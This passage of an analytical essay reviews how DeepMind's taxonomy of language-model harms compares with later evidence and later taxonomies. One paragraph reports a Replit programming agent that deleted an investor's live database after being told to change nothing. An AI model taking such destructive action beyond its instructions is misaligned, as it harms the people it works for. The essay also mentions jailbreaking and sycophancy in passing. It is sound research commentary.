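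Goldman has also tried to estimate the effect itself, which is the right quantity to measure, though the result depends on its model's assumptions. As of June 2026, the model put the net drag from AI at about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries. The bank does not see the matter as settled. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman expects the current market, with little hiring and little firing, to last another year.

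The strongest evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used records for millions of US workers up to June 2026 from the payroll company ADP. It found no evidence of economy-wide displacement. However, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, mentions software developers and customer service representatives as notable examples, and cites similar findings by other researchers in the US and the UK.

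I think AI probably explains some of the gap between young and experienced workers, but we can't tell how much from these data. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, and other critics pointed to earlier overhiring by technology companies, remote work and the after-effects of the pandemic (Fortune, 2026). Brynjolfsson has replied that whatever the effect is, it isn't going away. Persistence makes a passing shock a less likely explanation, but the cause could still be something other than AI. The gap itself is more informative, since a slump in demand for software should hurt both groups. But a firm under pressure usually stops hiring before it dismisses people, and that would hit the young first whatever the cause.

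This is the only one of the five risks with evidence at the fourth level, an effect measured across a population, but how much of that effect AI caused is disputed. The evidence also covers only part of the risk, because employment figures do not show whether work has become duller, faster or more closely controlled, which is what "worse jobs" meant in the taxonomy.

### How the expectations compare with the outcomes

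| Risk | Highest level of evidence | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring private traits | Shown in a test | Known victims |
| Fraud and scams | Harm to someone documented | Losses that would not have occurred without AI |
| Code for cyber attacks | Harm to someone documented, on Anthropic's account | The effect on the number and cost of attacks |
| Overreliance | Harm to someone documented | How common it is, and whether seeming human causes it |
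| Jobs | Effect on a population measured | AI's share of the effect, and data on job quality |

The taxonomy's most successful predictions were its specific ones. Personalised scam emails written by models work as well as an expert's, a criminal with little skill has used a model to build ransomware, and mass unemployment has not arrived. These correct predictions are better evidence of foresight than the prediction that somebody would commit fraud with a chatbot, which was easy to make.

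In several cases the harm took a form that the papers did not describe. They discussed models that guess a trait or write malware, but the most striking results of 2025 and 2026 involve agents that search for a person's name or carry out much of an attack. The taxonomy covers only text, so it excludes the losses from cloned voices and faked videos. Economists have so far measured inequality between younger and older workers in the same occupations, rather than between well-paid and badly paid new jobs.

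The gap between evidence of use and evidence of effect is widest for fraud and cyber attacks. Criminals clearly use language models, but scams and ransomware were common long before, and nobody has a good estimate of how much the models have added to them.

A score of five out of five would be misleading. These risks are among those that journalists, police and researchers have followed most closely, so evidence was more likely to turn up. They are also only half of the ten risks labelled anticipated in 2022. If we count all five as borne out and know nothing about the other five, the success rate for the ten could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. The score also depends on the standard used. All five pass if showing the risk in a test is enough, four pass if someone must have suffered harm, and at most one passes if the effect on a population must be known. The authors set no deadlines and mostly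 wrote that models "may" or "could" cause harm, so almost nothing could have counted as a failure.

A success rate would also miss harms that the taxonomy leaves out, such as damage that an agent does through its own actions, without a malicious user. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out a programming agent made by the company Replit when it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. He had instructed it to change nothing. Lemkin recovered the data, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Neither version of the taxonomy has an entry for this kind of harm, in which nobody had used the model to cause harm and Lemkin had not acted on a false statement from it. The omission is understandable, because in 2021 language models mostly produced text for people to read, but it has become more important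 as companies give agents access to their systems.

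## What later taxonomies kept and what they dropped

Later researchers have often reused the six risk areas but seldom the labels "observed" and "anticipated". Several make a similar distinction but put the boundary in different places, and some apply it to whole databases or research fields instead of individual risks.

### DeepMind's own revision

The DeepMind group soon turned from listing harms to measuring them. Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, in *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022), examined 17 benchmarks that measure harmful output from language models. None directly measured an unfair distribution of jobs, loans or other resources, and all differed greatly from how people use deployed products.

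A year later, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, extended the taxonomy to systems that produce images, audio and video. They combined it with other researchers' taxonomies and arrived at six revised areas:

- representation and toxicity harms
- misinformation harms
- information and safety harms
- malicious use
- human autonomy and integrity harms
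- socioeconomic and environmental harms

The areas resemble the earlier ones, but their contents changed. Information and safety harms include hazardous information, which restores the true but dangerous answers omitted in 2022. The example of a socioeconomic harm is underpaid work by data annotators, which the earlier papers had excluded because it comes from making a model. The area for human-computer interaction became one for human autonomy, so it is now named after what people may lose instead of the setting in which they may lose it.

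One short passage keeps the distinction but renames the two categories. "Established" risks have observed instances of harm, and "emerging" risks are anticipated from the foreseeable capabilities of AI systems. The overview table of the six areas does not show which risks are established and which are emerging.

Most of the 2023 paper is about evaluation, which Weidinger and colleagues divide into three layers, using misinformation as an example. At the capability layer, researchers test how often a system produces false statements. At the human interaction layer, they study whether people believe those statements, which depends on who the people are and whether the product labels its output as machine-made. At the systemic impact layer, they look for effects on a whole society, such as a loss of trust in the media. These effects also depend on whether the society has institutions that check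 facts.

In the 2022 taxonomy, a test of a model's output was enough to classify a risk as "observed". The 2023 scheme places the same test in the capability layer, where tests can give early warning of harm but do not measure the harm itself. A developer who has run a bias benchmark has therefore started to evaluate discrimination but still needs to evaluate it at the other two layers.

The layers resemble the four levels of evidence used above, but they describe where researchers look, not how much they have found. For example, an economist who forecasts the effect of language models on employment before anyone has lost a job is evaluating systemic impact, but the risk is still only anticipated.

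### What nobody was measuring

The 2023 paper also reviewed the evaluations that researchers had applied to generative AI by October of that year. In *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, a summary for DeepMind's website, Weidinger and Isaac (2023) reported that 85.6% of these evaluations tested capabilities, 9.1% examined human interaction and 5.3% examined systemic impact. About three-quarters dealt with text. The group found four evaluations of audio output and none of video.

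Representation harms were the best-covered area, with 83 evaluations, but 17% of these dealt with links between occupations and two genders, and few addressed disability, age, religion or social class. Coverage was particularly thin for information and safety, human autonomy, and socioeconomic and environmental harms.

Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) followed up with a more systematic search in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, reviewing over 200 evaluations published up to mid-December 2023. They found the same three gaps, in output types, risks and context. This time malicious use was among the worst-covered areas, along with human autonomy and socioeconomic harm.

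They also traced how a convenient but narrow test came to stand for a much wider harm. Researchers built two benchmarks, Winogender and Winobias, to check whether software could work out whom a pronoun refers to. Developers later used these benchmarks to measure social bias in large models, and the idea of testing links between gender and occupation then spread to image generators.

These gaps partly support the worry that risks with existing tests would attract more tests. Discrimination, where every risk was labelled observed in 2021, has the most evaluations, while the areas of autonomy and socioeconomic harm, where most risks were labelled anticipated, have few. But the reviews don't show that the labels caused this. Tests of text output take few resources, and companies tend to publish them when they release a model. Rauh and colleagues argue for looking beyond such tests because, without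 the context of real use, researchers can measure only what somebody has already anticipated.

### Starting from reported cases

Another way to find out which harms occur is to start with incidents. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, took 499 cases from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. They counted a risk as existing only if it had already harmed people, organisations or the environment.

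On paper, this is much stricter than the 2022 standard of evidence in language models. It corresponds to the third level of evidence, documented harm to someone, so neither GPT-3's association of Muslims with terrorism in a test nor a leak of passwords that nobody misused would be enough. It is broader in one way, though, because it covers images, audio and video as well as text.

In practice the standard was lower. Two researchers coded each incident for the type of output, up to two harms, up to two affected groups, and every contributing failure. When a report did not make clear whether anyone had been harmed, they assumed the worst case. In one incident, a chatbot had persuaded its user to have a dog put down. The coders assumed that the decision was wrong and the owner was seriously harmed, without knowing either. Some of the 499 cases therefore show a system in real use and a possible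 harm, which is only the second level.

#### What the incidents show

Malicious use contributed to 198 of the incidents, or 40%, and was the most common failure by a wide margin. The 2021 taxonomy classed all four malicious uses as anticipated. However, many of the reported cases involve deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or voices), which the taxonomy did not cover because it dealt with text models. Impersonation and identity theft appeared in 108 incidents and political manipulation in 95.

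Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system. Li and colleagues point out that tests of capabilities mainly address harms to users, such as false answers. If so, the 85.6% of evaluations that test capabilities are a poor match for the harms reported in the news.

Other harms hardly appear, with two environmental incidents, one of job loss and one of overreliance. The overreliance count depends partly on how incidents were coded. In their slide presentation *Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li and Bickersteth discussed the case of Zachariah Crabill, a Colorado lawyer who filed a motion citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They recorded the failures as hallucination (the model stating falsehoods as facts) and improper use, and the harms as damage to reputation and to legal rights. The previous section counts the very similar New York case as overreliance. Both classifications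 are reasonable, but they produce different totals.

#### What incident reports miss

The two collections define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up slowly rarely qualify. A data centre uses electricity every day, and an illustrator may lose commissions over several years, but a journalist would not report either as an incident. Li and colleagues chose not to guess at such long-term effects.

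Secrecy and publicity distort the counts too. A fake video of a politician is easy to recognise as a story about AI. An employee who secretly uses a chatbot at work has good reason not to report it, and a company doesn't have to publish the faults it finds before release. The study describes its data as probably unrepresentative of both the range of harms and their frequency. It also states that incident reports generally cannot establish what caused a harm.

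The high count for malicious use is good evidence that it happens, but these databases would probably miss environmental harm, so its low count is almost no evidence that such harm doesn't occur. The paper's advice to give priority to public disclosure and AI literacy may be right, but it relies on relative frequencies that these databases cannot measure reliably.

*Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of real-time warnings for chatbot users, covers many of the same risks as the DeepMind taxonomy but leaves out unequal access, lost jobs and environmental harm, which generally cannot be observed in a single conversation.

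### Risks on paper and harms in the news

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the risks that developers and researchers describe with real harms. The developers' descriptions came from model cards, the documents that accompany AI models, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Of about 461,000 cards, 64,116 had a section on risks, and most of those sections contained only an unfilled template. The researchers' descriptions came from 967 entries in *The AI risk repository*, and the real harms came from 869 cases in the AI Incident Database. The language model GPT-4o extracted and classified the risks that developers described, and agreed with human classifications in 84% of a sample of 50.

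The shares below are percentages of all the risks or incidents in each source.

| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Developers wrote mainly about discrimination and toxicity (44%, against 27% of incidents) and about technical failures and limitations (37%, against 24%). Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers overlook malicious use and misinformation. They do not criticise researchers for writing so much about socioeconomic harms, because these harms develop slowly and seldom make the news.

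The conclusion is convincing for developers and malicious use, where the gap is 4% against 22%. But the developers' figure includes thousands of copied passages, so it reflects what circulates on Hugging Face more than what each developer thinks. For researchers, the gap on malicious use is 17% against 22%, which is too small to call a blind spot.

Comparing shares at all is also a problem, because a taxonomy normally lists a risk once, whether it happens every day or has never happened. Malicious uses made up four of the 21 risks in the 2021 report, or 19%, which is close to their share of incidents. This similarity is not evidence of good forecasting, since Weidinger and colleagues could have changed the figure by splitting fraud into three entries.

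### Similar lines in other places

The labels survive most clearly in work on image generators. *Typology of Risks of Generative Text-to-Image Models* (Bird, Ungless and Kasirzadeh, 2023) sorts risks into "anticipated" and "observed". An anticipated risk is mainly one that researchers predict from their expertise, and an observed risk is one that has been studied empirically. This changes the distinction again, because a well-studied risk could count as observed even if researchers found little harm, while a harm that victims know about but nobody has studied might remain anticipated. The paper presents the distinction as its own proposal, but Atoosa Kasirzadeh was also one of the DeepMind taxonomy's 23 authors, so the distinction is unlikely to have been invented independently.

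*Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), which relates AI risks to the EU's AI Act, also includes anticipated and observed risks. It describes the six DeepMind areas among the earlier taxonomies it draws on.

#### Before or after deployment

*The AI risk repository* made the most thorough use of the six areas. Its March 2026 version held 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Peter Slattery and colleagues revised the 2022 taxonomy until it could accommodate the other documents' risks, ending with seven domains and 24 subdomains. The added domain covers failures and limitations of AI systems themselves, including systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones.

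The project recorded whether Weidinger and colleagues had labelled a risk observed or anticipated, but its final categories do not include this distinction. One subdomain combines leaking private information with inferring it correctly. These two risks had different labels in 2022, so neither label would fit the whole subdomain.

The repository does classify risks by timing, but this means the stage in a system's life at which a risk arises, not whether anyone has observed the harm. It places 13% of risks before deployment and 62% after it, and the rest span both stages or have no clear time. Underpayment of data annotators arises before deployment, and people have already documented it. A scam that uses a language model arises after deployment, whether or not anyone has yet carried one out. The repository also reports that the likelihood and severity of each risk could not be recorded, so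 a company can use it to check for omissions but not to rank its problems.

#### Two meanings of "emerging"

The second International AI Safety Report, prepared with help from more than 100 independent experts and published in February 2026, covers "emerging risks" from the most capable general-purpose systems. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, some of these risks are already causing real harm, while others are uncertain but could be severe. In DeepMind's 2023 paper, "emerging" meant anticipated, so a reader who applied that definition to the report would wrongly think it covers only harms that nobody has yet observed.

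Evidence of actual harm has grown. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* lists cyber attacks, misleading information and labour-market risks among its examples. It describes policymakers as facing an "evidence dilemma", because AI capabilities advance quickly and evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A taxonomy has a category for anticipated harms for much the same reason. This resemblance doesn't show influence, though, since almost anyone reviewing evidence about a new technology needs to separate documented harms from possible ones.

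#### Ethics and safety

Some later work treats the contrast between observed and anticipated harms as one between research communities. Domínguez Hernández, Krishna and colleagues, in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024), complain that policymakers attend to speculative catastrophes and neglect harms already under way. They identify 14 categories of risk and harm from a review of 167 papers, and sort the categories by whether they affect individuals, society or the living environment. But they use the papers as a guide to the range of concerns in the literature, so listing a category does not establish that the harm has occurred.

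Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety. They adapted six broad risk categories for ethics and seven for safety from the 2021 DeepMind report and two other works. The ethics categories cover biased decisions, emotional overreliance and the abuse of crowdworkers, among other risks. The safety categories include jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user). Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics researchers had long concentrated on injustice and tangible harms, while safety researchers mostly tried to anticipate risks from what AI systems can do.

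This is a plausible description of what the two fields publish, but it does not fit the DeepMind taxonomy. The 2021 report's anticipated risks included worse jobs and overreliance, which now look like typical ethics topics. The fields also share some concerns, including malicious use, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified 95.4% of the papers as not engaging substantively with the tensions between the fields.

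### Risk Cards and the single application

In *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards*, Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues (2023) called taxonomies invaluable for mapping harms but "too broad for individual risk assessments". For example, false information may be a high risk when someone asks a chatbot about politics and a low one when a novelist asks it for a plot, but a general taxonomy has the same entry for both uses.

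Their alternative is a short document for each specific risk, which people can reuse across models and products. A Risk Card does the following:

1. It names and describes the risk.
2. It gives evidence of harm or a realistic scenario.
3. It places the risk in existing taxonomies, including DeepMind's.
4. It lists who could suffer which kinds of harm.
5. It states what must happen for the harm to occur.
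6. It shows sample prompts and the harmful output they produced.

A team assessing a product can select the cards that apply and try similar prompts on its own model. Anyone can add or edit a card, so the collection can reflect more than the priorities of one company's researchers.

The objection is fair, although Weidinger and colleagues deliberately left out most risks specific to one application. The two tools do different jobs, and a developer who started from the cards alone could miss any harm for which nobody had written one. The cards' standard of evidence is also loose. Requiring a "realistic scenario" is not much more demanding than requiring that a risk be "sufficiently likely", though each card does show whether it relies on evidence or a scenario. The paper that introduced the cards also advises against naming the model that produced a sample output, because models change quickly.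 This makes the evidence harder to check, since a later reader cannot repeat the original test or tell how old the failure is.

### How far the influence reaches

Papers on AI risk routinely cite the taxonomy in a list of earlier work, so a citation alone is weak evidence of influence. The works below also used part of the taxonomy or share authors with it.

| Work | Connection with the DeepMind taxonomy | What happened to the labels |
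|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues (2023) | Revised the six areas | Became "established" and "emerging" |
| *Typology of Risks of Generative Text-to-Image Models* | Shares an author | Kept, with new definitions |
| *The AI risk repository* | Developed its domains from the 2022 version | Recorded, but absent from the final categories |
| Li and colleagues | Based their list of harms partly on the 2023 revision | Replaced by a test for "existing" risks |
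| Rao and colleagues | Classified risks with the 2023 revision and the repository's domains | Replaced by a comparison with incidents |
| Derczynski and colleagues | Reprinted the 2021 risks as categories for their cards | Replaced by evidence or a scenario |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Adapted risk categories partly from the 2021 report | Similar contrast drawn between fields |

There is therefore good evidence that the risk areas influenced later taxonomies, with much of that influence now coming through the 2023 revision and the repository. The labels "observed" and "anticipated" have had little influence, and the one work that clearly kept both shares an author with the original.

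None of these researchers explains why they dropped the labels. A likely reason is that the labels go out of date. "Malicious use" works as well as a heading in 2026 as it did in 2021, but "anticipated" stopped being true of fraud within about two years, so someone has to keep checking whether such labels still apply. A dated incident report or a reference on a Risk Card stays useful longer because a reader can see the evidence and decide whether it is still enough.
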